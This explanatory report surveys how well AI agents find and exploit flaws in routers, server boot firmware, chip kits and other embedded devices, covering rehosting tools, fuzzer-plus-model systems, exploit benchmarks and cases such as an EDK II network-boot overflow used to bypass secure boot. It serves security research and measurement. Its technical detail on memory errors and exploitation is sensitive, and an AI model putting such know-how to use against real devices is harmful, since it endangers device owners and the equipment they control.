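# Can frontier AI models find and exploit vulnerabilities in hardware and embedded systems?

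## What counts as finding or exploiting a flaw in a device

An embedded system is a computer built into a device to do a fixed job. Routers, televisions, car parts and industrial controllers all contain one. Firmware is the software stored in the device that starts it and runs its hardware. Like any software, firmware contains mistakes. A vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a mistake that lets someone break a security rule the device should enforce, such as the rule that only the owner may change the settings. Circuits can have vulnerabilities too, because engineers design them in code and make mistakes there.

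Security researchers have looked for such flaws for decades, by hand and with automatic tools, and they now also use AI agents. An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, that repeatedly uses tools and reads the results before taking its next step. Reports that a model has "found a flaw" in a device or "hacked" it have become common, but these phrases can describe very different results. Pointing out suspicious code in a router is a much smaller achievement than taking the router over, and an attacker who has taken it over may still be unable to do physical damage with it.

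### The layers of a home router

A home router is built around a chip that combines the processor with the network hardware. Engineers write the chip's circuit as code, at the register-transfer level (RTL), and a factory turns the design into silicon. Nobody can change the circuit after that, so the most anyone can do about a flaw in routers already sold is work around it in software.

In *Anchors that Don't Lift*, Badola, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of 306 home and small-office devices from five brands, including D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. Five chip companies accounted for 94.7 percent of the chips the researchers could identify.

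When the owner switches the router on, a small program fixed in the chip loads the boot code, which prepares the memory and starts the operating system. The chip company often supplies this layer too. OpenWrt's *Linksys E2500 v3*, a page by volunteers who write replacement firmware for routers, reproduces the start-up messages of one model, whose boot code was built in July 2015 and carries a Broadcom copyright notice for 2000 to 2008. In many devices the boot code also performs secure boot, a check that lets only approved software run. That check depends on a root of trust, a chip or part of a chip that the device also uses to prove its identity. A brand can usually update the boot code, but brands do so sparingly because a failed update at this layer can leave the router unable to start.

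The operating system runs above the boot code, and on a home router it is nearly always Linux. Fraunhofer FKIE (2022), a German research institute, unpacked the firmware of 109 routers and found Linux in every one. The chip company, rather than the router brand, usually picks the version of Linux. It strips that version down, adds drivers (the programs through which the operating system controls the radio and other parts) and supplies the result as a software development kit. A contract manufacturer builds the firmware from the kit, and the brand sells the finished router. Volunteers also write drivers, but those for some wireless hardware are still poor or missing, according to OpenWrt's *SoC (System on a Chip)*. Chip companies often supply the kit only as machine code, so a brand may ship software that its own staff cannot read. *Harzer Roller* (2019) describes the practice as an obstacle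 to testing.

Old software passes down this chain. In 11 of the 40 kits that Badola and colleagues could date, the Linux version had already lost its security support by the year the chip came out. Manufacturers further down rarely updated it. In the 174 cases where the researchers could compare the kit's Linux version with the finished product's, the product's version was newer in only 12.

Network services, the programs that answer requests from other machines, run at the top. One of them serves the settings page that the owner opens in a browser. The brand and its contractor write some of these services, and others come with the kit. ONEKEY, a firmware analysis company, found flaws in a Broadcom kit service that helps devices on a home network find one another. Broadcom had apparently fixed them as early as 2011, but products that Cisco and Linksys released years later still contained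 them.

Everything from the boot code upward can change after sale if the brand issues an update and the owner installs it. From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will oblige manufacturers to deal with flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. On some models, the owner can also replace the brand's firmware with OpenWrt, unless the maker has locked the boot code or the router accepts only firmware with the maker's digital signature. Forescout, a security company, argues that such locks add to the backlog of unfixed flaws, but they also keep out firmware that an attacker has altered.

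An update may also fail to fix the flaw. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) traces a flaw in the controller that administrators use to manage Supermicro servers remotely. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. The researchers' team bypassed that fix and the next one, and a third round of fixes came out in January 2026.

### Why devices are harder to test than ordinary software

Testers of ordinary software can usually run as many copies as their budget allows and watch for crashes, often with access to the source code. They lose most of these advantages when testing devices.

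Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018) write in *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash* that source code for devices is very rarely available. Linux is a partial exception because its license obliges brands to publish their versions, and Badola and colleagues collected 859 such packages. For the rest, a tester has to use a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs an approximation of the source from machine code. Matrosov and Pagani counted 8.9 million lines of reconstructed code in a server's management controller, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

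Testing on the device itself is slow because a restart after a bad input can take minutes, and every extra copy of the device costs money. Researchers therefore try rehosting, which means running the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. But firmware depends on particular hardware that the emulator lacks. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TP-Link camera whose emulated software loops forever because a file that signals readiness never appears, and a router whose start-up script stalls because hardware settings are missing. The paper's system uses a language model to diagnose such failures and repair them one after another. It got network services to answer requests in 19 of 21 Linux-based firmware images.

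Smaller devices are harder still. Many sensors and appliances run on a microcontroller, a complete computer on one chip, whose firmware is a single block of code. In *SoK*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) tried existing tools on 4,571 samples of such firmware. Only 1,580 (34.5 percent) ran well enough in any tool for fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed input and watching for failures. On average, the fuzzers reached about a tenth of the code. Each fuzzer crashed more than a third of the samples it could run, but most of those crashes were emulator errors. None of the emulators used a language model, so these results show what AI agents have to start from, and agents may be able to do better.

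Even a device that runs normally may show nothing when a flaw takes effect. Muench and colleagues planted five kinds of memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, in each of two widely used programs. They triggered all ten errors on a small computer with desktop Linux, a Linksys router, a Foscam camera and a microcontroller board. The Linux computer crashed every time. The router crashed at once in seven cases and after a delay in three. The camera crashed or restarted in four cases and kept running in the other six. The microcontroller never crashed. It froze in three cases and kept running on damaged memory in the other seven, sometimes with wrong results. A tester who relied on crashes would have missed most of the flaws on the camera and microcontroller, and an agent that learns from its own test results would have had little to learn from.

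### Five levels of result

People use the word "hack" for nearly every step between first suspecting a flaw and causing real-world damage. This section separates those steps into five levels of result.

1. A suspected flaw is a report, from a person or a tool, that something in the device looks wrong.
2. A confirmed flaw is one that somebody has checked: the fault is in the product as sold, and an outsider can reach it.
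3. A proof of concept is a test that sets the flaw off and so shows others that it is real. It need not give control of the device.
4. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw to gain something. At this level the gain is control of the device.
5. A physical effect is a change outside the device's own circuits, such as a door that opens or a pump that stops.

A router might have a settings page where the owner types a name for each device in the house. An AI model reads the firmware and reports that the page never checks the length of the name, so a very long one would overwrite neighboring memory. This is only a suspected flaw, because another part of the program may shorten every name first, or the manufacturer may have disabled the page on this router.

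Such false alarms are common. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 search firmware with decompilers. One agent reported that a device protected its Bluetooth traffic with blank encryption keys. The researchers insisted on a test, and agents in this project asked people to buy a radio recorder and operate the hardware for such tests. The recorded traffic was not encrypted at all, because the firmware's settings never activated the code that used those keys. The agent then withdrew its report.

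Suppose a second researcher checks the imaginary flaw by tracing the name through the program. They find no other check, and they find that the settings page is enabled on the retail model. This confirms the flaw, though nobody has triggered it yet. For a proof of concept, the researcher enters an overlong name on their own router, and the settings page stops responding for a few seconds. On a device like the microcontroller board above, the same test might have had no visible effect, and the flaw would have remained confirmed only by analysis of the program.

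Taking control of the router is much harder than crashing its settings page. The attacker has to use a stray memory overwrite to run instructions of their own choosing, and the router's memory protections may prevent this. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how often models could get from a crash to control in ordinary software, using Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model was given 41 known flaws, with the source code and official fix for each, and allowed 300 rounds of work per flaw. The eight tested models that were publicly available as of May 2026 nearly always reached the faulty code and often crashed it, but only GPT-5.5 took control, and on a single flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on public release, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41.

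An attacker who controls the imaginary router can send the boiler any command that the router could send. If the boiler has its own cut-out at a fixed temperature, the attacker cannot overheat it but could still turn the heating off in January. At the fifth level, what an attacker can do with control depends on the equipment connected to the device.

Some attacks skip levels, changing what a device does without first taking over its software. Muench and colleagues recount that in 2010 Koscher and colleagues sent altered messages over a car's internal network and found some that unlocked all the doors and others that kept the horn sounding. In 2013 Almgren and colleagues sent malformed input to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that operate machines such as pumps and valves. Some of the flaws they found left a controller unresponsive until someone cut its power.

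### How much of the work the model did

The same exploit can come from a model working alone or from an expert who used a model for the tedious parts. Autonomy is how much of a task the model completes without human direction or correction, and it can vary within one task. Bajaj and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for a Linux kernel flaw that had gone undetected through more than four years of testing, but the model could not do it unaided. After a fuzzer produced a crash, the agent worked out the cause and wrote a proof of concept in several hours without manual effort. For the exploit, the researchers gave it a collection of known techniques. It was then stuck for two days on one of the kernel's protections, until a human expert found a way past it using an unrelated part of the kernel. With some further correction, the agent finished the exploit, which won a $10,000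 bounty from Google.

A model's results also depend on its scaffold, the software, tools and access that let it work as an agent. Lee and Brumley tested every model in three setups: with the same six tools, with coaching along the way, and in the program its vendor supplies. With only the six tools, GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw, which it used to redirect the browser engine's execution. In its vendor's program, it went further with the same flaw and ran code of its choosing.

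Uplift is how much more, or how much faster, a person achieves with the model than without it. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not, so a single success such as the kernel exploit is not enough.

Searches are also measured by precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the search finds. If a device has 20 real flaws and an agent reports 50, of which 10 are real, its precision is 10/50, or 20 percent, and its recall is 10/20, or 50 percent. When precision is low, the reports take people time to sort through. Bajaj and colleagues found that most of the flaws their agents suspected in Windows drivers were false, and a human still had to sort them. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real product, so testers use software with known or planted flaws.

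The router study shows how much these counts can depend on the method. Badola and colleagues counted 4,249 known flaws for D-Link's devices when they looked flaws up by Linux version number, but only 43 when they searched the published source code for the faulty passages. If the second count were complete, the first method's precision would be about 1 percent. The second count is probably incomplete, because the search covers only flaws for which somebody has written a search pattern, so the second method gains precision but loses some recall.

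### Four kinds of evidence

Disclosed flaws are those that a maker or researcher has made public, usually with an entry in the CVE catalog, which gives each known flaw a number. An entry is good evidence that a flaw exists but weak evidence that it endangers anyone. SAFECode, a software industry association, points out that a flaw in the catalog is not necessarily being exploited. An entry also omits the number of false reports its finder discarded first. Flaws often become public late, because researchers and makers usually agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep a flaw secret while the maker prepares a fix. Bajaj and colleagues withheld the product names and details of their firmware findings while makers dealt with the flaws, so outsiders cannot check the findings until this information is published.

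Researchers' demonstrations, such as the kernel exploit, show that a particular model, scaffold and group of people can achieve a result, but not how often they would succeed. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so ten published device takeovers could have come from twelve attempts or a thousand. Readers also have to rely on the researchers' own account of how much they helped the model.

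A controlled test gives models fixed tasks under fixed conditions and counts both failures and successes, so it is the best source of success rates and fair comparisons between models. Its weakness is that it differs from real use. For example, *ExploitBench* supplied the fix for every flaw, which shows an attacker where to look, and involved no devices. Failure in such a test is also weaker evidence than success, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or if allowed to do more work.

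Recorded attacks are the only kind of evidence that shows somebody used a flaw against real victims. They are a poor guide to AI's role, because a compromised router looks much the same whether or not the attacker used a model, and many attacks on devices go unnoticed. European records should improve because, since 11 September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited flaw in their products to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours of learning of it. The final report must describe the flaw, the fix and, where the information is available, the attacker, but the required contents don't include whether the attacker used AI.

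## Finding flaws in device software from its source code

Source code is the easiest form of device software for a language model to search because it includes the names and comments that programmers wrote, most of which are missing from the machine code in a finished device. Device makers seldom publish their own programs, but much of the software they build on is public, including Linux, the project behind most servers' boot code, and some of the development kits that chip companies supply. A flaw in one of these shared projects can affect products from many companies.

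### How a model reviews code

An agent that reviews source code uses much the same tools as a programmer. It opens a file and looks for places where data arrives from outside, such as a network message or a form on a settings page. Then it follows that data through the program. If the program copies the data into memory, the agent works out how much room is available and searches other files for a check on the data's length. If it finds no check, or one that looks wrong, it reports a suspected flaw.

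Some agents also test whether a suspected flaw is real. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes a Claude model that, on its own initiative, wrote a proof of concept for a flaw in CGIF, a library for creating GIF images. In another program, the model found one flaw and then checked whether the same mistake occurred elsewhere in the code.

Researchers have to give a model a large project in pieces. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used a script that pointed Claude Code, the company's programming agent, at one Linux kernel file at a time. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* explains that this kept the agent from finding the same flaw repeatedly. One of the flaws it found had been in the kernel's network file-sharing code since 2003. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*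 (2026) reports that Carlini had identified five kernel flaws by April 2026 and that hundreds of other candidates still needed human review.

Fuzzing, an older automatic method, runs a program many times with randomly altered inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. In the imaginary router described above, an overlong device name overwrites neighboring memory. A fuzzer would find this flaw by trying thousands of random names on the settings page until one was long enough to crash it. This requires no understanding of the program, and the crash is evidence of a flaw. But the program has to run, which is often hard to arrange for device software, and the fuzzer has to produce the right input. To trigger the file-sharing flaw in Linux, for example, an attacker needs two machines that coordinate their requests to the server, so a fuzzer that imitated only one machine would never find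 it.

A rule-based scanner, also called a static analyzer, checks the code against predefined patterns without running it. One rule might flag every place where the program copies data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the data's length. The scanner would catch the router flaw within seconds and give the same answer every time. It would probably also flag many harmless copies, because a simple rule does not check whether another part of the program has already shortened the data. It would also miss any mistake that no rule covers.

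Like the scanner, a model can review code that it cannot run. It is not limited to a list of patterns, and it can compare what the code does with what a comment or a network standard says it should do. Carlini chose the file-sharing flaw as an example because finding it required understanding the file-sharing protocol in detail. However, a model's report is only an argument and may contain a mistake, so somebody has to check it. Two runs on the same code can also produce different reports.

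Fuzzing and AI agents work well together. For the kernel exploit by Bajaj and colleagues, a fuzzer produced a crash, and an agent then developed the exploit from it.

### One flaw in the boot code of most servers

Boot code was an early target for AI review. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that its researchers had used its Security Copilot assistant to help find 20 new flaws in three open-source bootloaders, the programs that load an operating system. Two of the three, U-Boot and Barebox, are common in embedded systems. Microsoft estimated that the assistant had saved its researchers about a week of work.

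The most prominent case since then concerns servers. The first software a server runs is its UEFI firmware, named after the industry standard it follows. It does the same job as a router's boot code, including secure boot. Most hardware makers build it from EDK II, an open-source project run by the TianoCore community. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which reproduces a report by Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, adds that virtually all specialist suppliers of UEFI firmware use this code extensively.

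In October 2026 TianoCore published an advisory about CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in the part of EDK II that loads an operating system over a network. Companies routinely start servers this way when they set up many at once. The firmware copies incoming network error messages into a fixed-size buffer but miscalculates the length of oversized messages, so they spill over into neighboring memory.

According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker needs no password but must reach the server while it is booting over the network. Booting this way takes between a few seconds and a few minutes, and the attacker must already be on the local network (Faisal, *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, 2026). The attacker can reliably crash the server and stop it from starting, but to run their own code, they must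 also know which firmware build it uses. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review pipeline built on the company's Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a report, the pipeline cross-checks the models' candidate flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. These filters are meant to solve the problem Carlini had with Linux, where the model produced candidates faster than people could check them.

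In its laboratory, Google's team then built an attack that kept the machine running after the memory error and disabled the firmware's signature checks. The machine started an unsigned operating system even though secure boot was still on. The Hacker News calls this a proof of concept, but it also meets this report's definition of an exploit because it gave the team control of how the machine started.

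The Hacker News credits this attack to Google's team, not to Gemini, so it is not evidence that the model can write such an exploit. The result is also narrow, because Google showed the bypass on vulnerable firmware in one laboratory, and running code on any other machine depends on that machine's firmware build (Reyes, 2026, *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*).

An unreleased Anthropic model, which the company describes as an internal research model, found the same flaw in early September. It worked from the source code alone, with no crash records or testing tools to suggest where the problem lay. According to Faisal, the model picked out the code that copies the error messages and examined what would happen if a message were abnormally large. Anthropic then reproduced the flaw in a laboratory.

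The model also wrote most of what a maintainer needs to deal with a flaw: a fix, automated tests for the corrected code, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules that help defenders detect attacks. Anthropic's researchers verified this work before sending the fix to TianoCore, whose developers refined it and added it to EDK II on 15 October. Server makers still had to build it into their own firmware.

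It is harder to tell how much people contributed to the discovery. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes the discovery as joint work by Anthropic staff and the model. TianoCore's advisory credits Alex Matrosov of Anthropic, a firmware security specialist who also co-wrote the Supermicro study described above, and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google. Somebody also had to choose the code to search, and this code was an obvious choice because in February TianoCore had ranked the package that contains it as the most urgent of those without a maintainer. The model found the mistake in code that people already had reason to distrust, which does not test whether it could pick out a weak component in an unfamiliar product.

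### Why nobody reported it for 18 years

The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Faisal reports that maintainers had since revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. In November 2010, developers carried the mistake into the code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Quarkslab, a French security company, disclosed nine flaws in EDK II's IPv6 network code in January 2024, but this one was not among them.

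The type of mistake probably explains part of this. The code calculates a length before copying a message, so a scanner looking for missing length checks, or a hurried reader, might well have missed the error. The calculation goes wrong only with messages much larger than normal network error messages. A fuzzer would have had to produce such a message while imitating a network boot closely enough for the firmware to accept it. Neglect may also have contributed, because the package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

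Anthropic takes the double discovery as a warning that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. According to Faisal's summary, the two companies found it within weeks of each other, but the dates in The Hacker News are about four months apart. Even so, two discoveries in four months, after 18 years without a public report, are unlikely to be a coincidence, and better models are the most likely explanation. The package's poor reputation may also have led both companies to examine it, in which case the overlap is weaker evidence of how easily others would find flaws in code that attracts less attention.

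### Network stacks and chip kits

Both searches examined a single project, EDK II, and are known for the same flaw. A broader Forescout study in November 2026 used AI to examine 10 network stacks, the software that lets devices send and receive data over a network. Makers of small devices usually take a stack from a supplier or an open project instead of writing their own, so the same stack can end up in very different products. Forescout validated 99 flaws, of which 66 were new.

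The company put the time at 90 hours, compared with about nine months. This comparison does not measure uplift, and the size of the time saving depends on what the two figures cover. Nine months of one person's working time is about 1,500 hours, roughly 17 times as long as 90 hours, while nine calendar months is about 6,600 hours, or 73 times as long. It also matters whether the 90 hours include the time people spent checking the reports, since checking is often the slowest step.

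The figure of 99 also says nothing about precision, because it covers only the flaws that passed validation and leaves out the false alarms.

AISLE, a company that sells AI code review, examined ESP-IDF, the software kit that the chip company Espressif supplies for its ESP32 chips. The ESP32 is one of the most widely used families of embedded chips, and it runs smart-home devices, industrial sensors and medical accessories. AISLE's agents found four flaws, three of them high-severity. One was in the code that reads JPEG images, two were in the Bluetooth code, and one was in a feature that helps a device join a Wi-Fi network.

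The mistakes resemble the one in EDK II. In each case the code mishandles the size or number of incoming items, then reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for them. In one of the Bluetooth flaws, for example, the code lists the services another device offers but does not stop when the list is full, so a nearby device that announces too many services can overwrite memory.

Researcher Pavel Kohout verified the four flaws and reported them to Espressif, which has fixed them. AISLE does not describe taking over a finished product, and a device is at risk from one of these flaws only if its maker uses the part of the kit that contains it.

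Forescout and AISLE sell security products, and Google and Anthropic sell access to models, so their commercial interests affect which results the public hears about. A company gains from announcing that its agents found four flaws in a famous kit, but has little reason to announce that they spent a week on another kit and found nothing. The reported flaws are still real, since TianoCore and Espressif changed their code in response.

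### How many flaws the models missed

These discoveries don't measure recall, the share of existing flaws that a model finds. A model that found one serious flaw in EDK II's network code may have found the only one left or missed dozens that were harder to find.

One way to make a rough estimate of how many flaws the code contains is to compare two independent searches of it. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 5 flaws are on both lists. The second search found 5 of the first one's 20, which suggests a recall of 25 percent. Its 15 flaws would then be a quarter of the total, so the code would contain about 60. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are easier to find and both searches tend to find those. Two language models may also overlook the same kinds of mistake. Google and Anthropic are known to have found one flaw in common, but an estimate would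 require the full list of what each found in the same code.

Another way to estimate recall is to compare the 33 already known flaws found in Forescout's study with the total number of known flaws in the 10 stacks when the search began. If that total were 40, recall for known flaws would be about 80 percent, but if it were 330, recall would be 10 percent. Even this estimate could be too high, because the AI may have read about some of the known flaws during training. Tests with planted flaws avoid that problem, and researchers have used them to measure recall on circuit designs.

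AI models have missed important flaws. According to Eclypsium, a firmware security company, Anthropic's Mythos model failed to find a flaw in the Linux kernel called Bad Epoll. The company adds that a model's written reasoning can still draw a researcher's attention to suspicious behavior when the model does not recognize the flaw. AISLE announced in September 2026 that it had found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE competes with those systems, so it had a reason to publicize the contrast, but curl's maintainers fixed all six flaws. An empty result from one AI system is therefore weak evidence that code is safe.

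The number of failed searches matters just as much for judging what a discovery costs. Anthropic published a rare figure of this kind for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in which Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw. According to the company's account, quoted in PC Gamer, the successful run cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. More than 900 of those runs must therefore have found nothing new. Anthropic warned that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which run will succeed.

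AISLE gives no comparable count for ESP-IDF of the reports Kohout rejected or the other projects its agents searched without finding anything. For EDK II, it would help to know how many candidates Google's engineers rejected after the pipeline had filtered them, and how much other firmware Anthropic's model read without finding anything serious. With those numbers, a device maker could estimate the cost of searching its own code and how far to trust a search that found nothing.

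## Finding flaws in firmware without its source code

Outsiders looking for flaws in a device usually have to work from its machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor carries out. The maker produces this code by compiling, or translating, the source code. Outsiders get the machine code from an update file on the maker's website or read it from the device's memory chip.

In the imaginary router's source code, one line might copy a "device name" into a block of memory called "name buffer", and another might set the size of that block at 32 characters. In machine code, the copy is a few instructions that move bytes from one numbered location to another. No label shows that the bytes are a name a stranger can choose, or where the block ends. Anyone looking for the flaw has to work out both from how the rest of the program uses those locations.

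Without source code, testers also lose a convenient way to confirm suspected flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) relied on AddressSanitizer for open-source programs. This tool detects when a program touches memory it should not. All 112 flaws they sent to Firefox's developers from a test of Claude Opus 4.6 were real. Programmers normally add AddressSanitizer when they compile a program, so testers without the source code usually cannot use it.

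### From machine code to readable code

A disassembler translates machine code into readable instructions one at a time. A decompiler also rebuilds loops, conditions and function calls. It uses placeholders for names that no longer exist, and it has to guess what kind of data each memory location holds.

Those guesses affect how well an agent can search. Bajaj and colleagues had agents look for flaws in several Windows drivers, which mostly come without source code. The agents raised far fewer false suspicions when the decompiler correctly recognized structures, which are blocks of memory that hold several related items. If a decompiler mistakes a structure for a single number, code that reads the structure's fourth item can look as if it reads past the end of that number. The researchers also had a language model give the variables and functions meaningful names, which further improved the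 agents' suspicions. These names are guesses too, and a wrong one could mislead the agent.

The agents tended to fixate on patterns that appear throughout decompiled code and sometimes ignored what the driver was for. Bajaj and colleagues therefore asked them to first describe the driver's features and imagine what might go wrong, and only then read the code in detail.

The agents used symbolic execution to rule out false suspicions without running the drivers. This technique works out mathematically whether any input could make a program reach a given point. It eliminated many suspicions, for example where an agent had overlooked a length check in another function. But the researchers limited it to three layers of function calls, and the agents rarely produced an input that would trigger the suspected flaw.

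Bajaj and colleagues conclude that language models are not effective on machine code unless a tool first makes it more readable. An accident in their project suggests that the tool can be quite basic. They had told an agent to search a closed-source Apple driver with a decompiler, but the decompiler was not running. The agent used a simple disassembler instead and still found problems.

Even with good decompiled code, a tool that only reads the code may be unable to tell which function will run next, because programs often pick it from a table in memory. *FirmAgent*, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, describes a Trendnet router with a flaw in a function reached through such a table. Existing tools struggle to connect the incoming request to that function, so they miss the flaw.

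Tools that only read code are also poor at recognizing where outside data enters a program. Ji and colleagues tested HermeScan, which they consider the most accurate tool available for this, on six firmware images. Only 21.6 percent of the functions it marked as entry points accepted outside data, and about 70 percent of the suspicious paths it traced from them were false alarms.

### Running firmware without the device

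A tester who can run the firmware can watch where the data goes instead of inferring it. Rehosting allows this without the device, but the emulator then has to supply whatever the firmware expects from its hardware. Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *FirmPilot*, describe four common kinds of failure:

- The emulator starts the wrong program first, or a start-up script looks for storage that only the real device has.
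- Settings are missing, because a router keeps them in a separate memory that the firmware image does not include.
- The network connections differ from the ones the firmware expects.
- Several services depend on one another, and only some of them start.

Fixing one failure often reveals another. Once the right program starts, the settings page may quit because it cannot find the router's network address. When a tester supplies the address, the page may start but wait for requests on a connection the emulator does not have. Older rehosting systems make a fixed set of repairs in a single pass, so they tend to fail on devices their designers did not foresee.

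FirmPilot, a research system from July 2026, uses five agents to repeat the cycle of running and repairing firmware. One agent searches the web and public code for information about the device, and another plans which repair to try next. The other three propose changes to the start-up files, stored settings and network. None of them can edit the firmware freely. Ordinary software checks and applies each proposal and restarts the firmware, then fixed tests determine whether the change helped. Without these limits, a model might get a program to run by inventing settings that no real device has, and later tests on that program would reveal little about real devices.

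Shen and colleagues tested FirmPilot on 10,033 images of Linux-based firmware. It got a web service to respond on 5,256 of them, or 52.4 percent. FirmAE, a widely used rehosting system that works from fixed templates, succeeded on 25.5 percent, and Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, succeeded on 5.4 percent.

On FirmAE's public test set of 1,122 images, the two rehosting systems scored almost the same, with 79.4 percent for FirmAE and 82.2 percent for FirmPilot. The agents seem to help most with devices that do not fit FirmAE's templates.

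An emulated web service may respond and still behave differently from the one on the real device, so the researchers also ran ordinary security tools on the rehosted firmware. They manually validated 193 findings from RouterSploit, a public toolkit that tests routers for known flaws. The emulation was therefore realistic enough for some practical testing, but these findings do not show that agents can discover new flaws. Nearly half of the images still had no working web service. To look for flaws in those images, an agent would have to rely on reading the code, or somebody would have to buy the device.

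### Combining a fuzzer with a model

FirmAgent, which Ji and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, uses a fuzzer to find where outside data enters a program and a language model to work out where that data goes. The researchers had noticed that fuzzing does only the first of these well. On six firmware images, their fuzzer reached about 90 percent of the places where outside data entered along a suspicious path, but only 25 percent of the risky operations at the other end, such as copying data into a fixed-size block of memory.

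Data usually enters early in a function, while the risky operation often comes after several conditions that random input seldom meets. On one Netgear device, for example, the faulty code runs only if the stored settings put the device in one of two modes. If the device is in another mode, a fuzzer that changes only the web request will never reach the faulty code, but a model that reads the function can follow the data past the condition.

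FirmAgent first lists the functions that answer web requests, to give the fuzzer its targets. The fuzzer then sends requests to the rehosted service and records where the data lands in memory and which functions call which. One agent uses those records to follow the data through the code and judge whether any check along the way makes it harmless. A second agent adapts one of the fuzzer's inputs into a proof of concept. The fuzzer does not call the model while it runs, which avoids the cost of frequent model calls.

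The researchers compared FirmAgent with four existing tools on 14 firmware images from real devices. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

| Tool | Method | Real flaws found | Precision | False alarms (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirmAgent | Fuzzing and language model | 182 | 91% | 18 |
| HermeScan | Reads code without running it | 71 | 33% | 144 |
| Hy-FirmFuzz | Fuzzing and code analysis | 13 | 100% | 0 |
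| EmTaint | Reads code without running it | 10 | 37% | 17 |
| Greenhouse | Fuzzing | 8 | 40% | 12 |

Of the 182 flaws FirmAgent found, 137 were buffer overflows, like the one in the imaginary router. The other 45 were command injections, in which outside data becomes part of a command that the device runs. The researchers classed 140 of the flaws as previously unknown, and 17 had CVE numbers by publication. About 92 percent of the automatically written proofs of concept worked without correction.

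The 14 images contain at least 182 real flaws, so HermeScan found at most 39 percent of them and Greenhouse at most 4 percent. The share that FirmAgent found is unknown.

FirmAgent works only on firmware that a tester can rehost, so its results provide little evidence about the many images on which even FirmPilot could not start a web service. It also looks for flaws in the network services of Linux-based devices, so its precision of 91 percent may not carry over to boot code or the single-block firmware of microcontrollers.

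### General-purpose agents on real firmware

Bajaj and colleagues searched the firmware of several small embedded products alongside agents built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without a system built for the purpose. Their paper describes how the agents went wrong, but it gives no counts of flaws or false alarms for this work, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

The agents did best when they could trace the firmware back to source code. The researchers first had them identify the open-source projects that the maker had probably built into the firmware, such as network software. The agents then checked whether known flaws in those projects were still present and read the public source code for new ones. Finally, they returned to the firmware to check that the product contained the faulty code and could reach it.

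When the researchers skipped these steps and only asked for flaws, the agents produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong. The agents also needed people to insist on tests, as with the false alarm about Bluetooth encryption.

The firmware analysis was also too long for the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. This was an even bigger problem without a decompiler. Written notes helped only partly, because the agents did not always update them or keep them consistent. The researchers therefore had the agent create specialist agents, such as one for Bluetooth and one for satellite positioning, so that each had to track only one part of the firmware.

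Newer models may have less trouble. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The models were given the flaws, and the test did not involve firmware, but the researchers also make claims about software without source code in the same April 2026 announcement.

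According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from machine code that has been stripped of names. They then gave the model both versions and ran it many times, asking it to look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the original where appropriate. They say they used this method to find flaws and develop exploits in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and to find firmware flaws that let them "root" smartphones, or gain full control of the phone's operating system.

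Outsiders can verify very little of this. None of the flaws had a public fix at the time, so Anthropic did not name any phone or manufacturer. It also did not say how many attempts this work took or how many false reports it produced.

For two of the closed-source results, Anthropic published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the file in April. Until then, readers can't learn anything about the contents from the hash, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could even be empty. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the manufacturer. In July 2026, before that period had ended for flaws reported in April, its page still listed only the hashes.

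One of the two hashes is for a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen, and the other is for a remote attack that disables an operating system. Neither description mentions firmware or root access, so the claim about rooting phones might remain unproven even after Anthropic releases both files.

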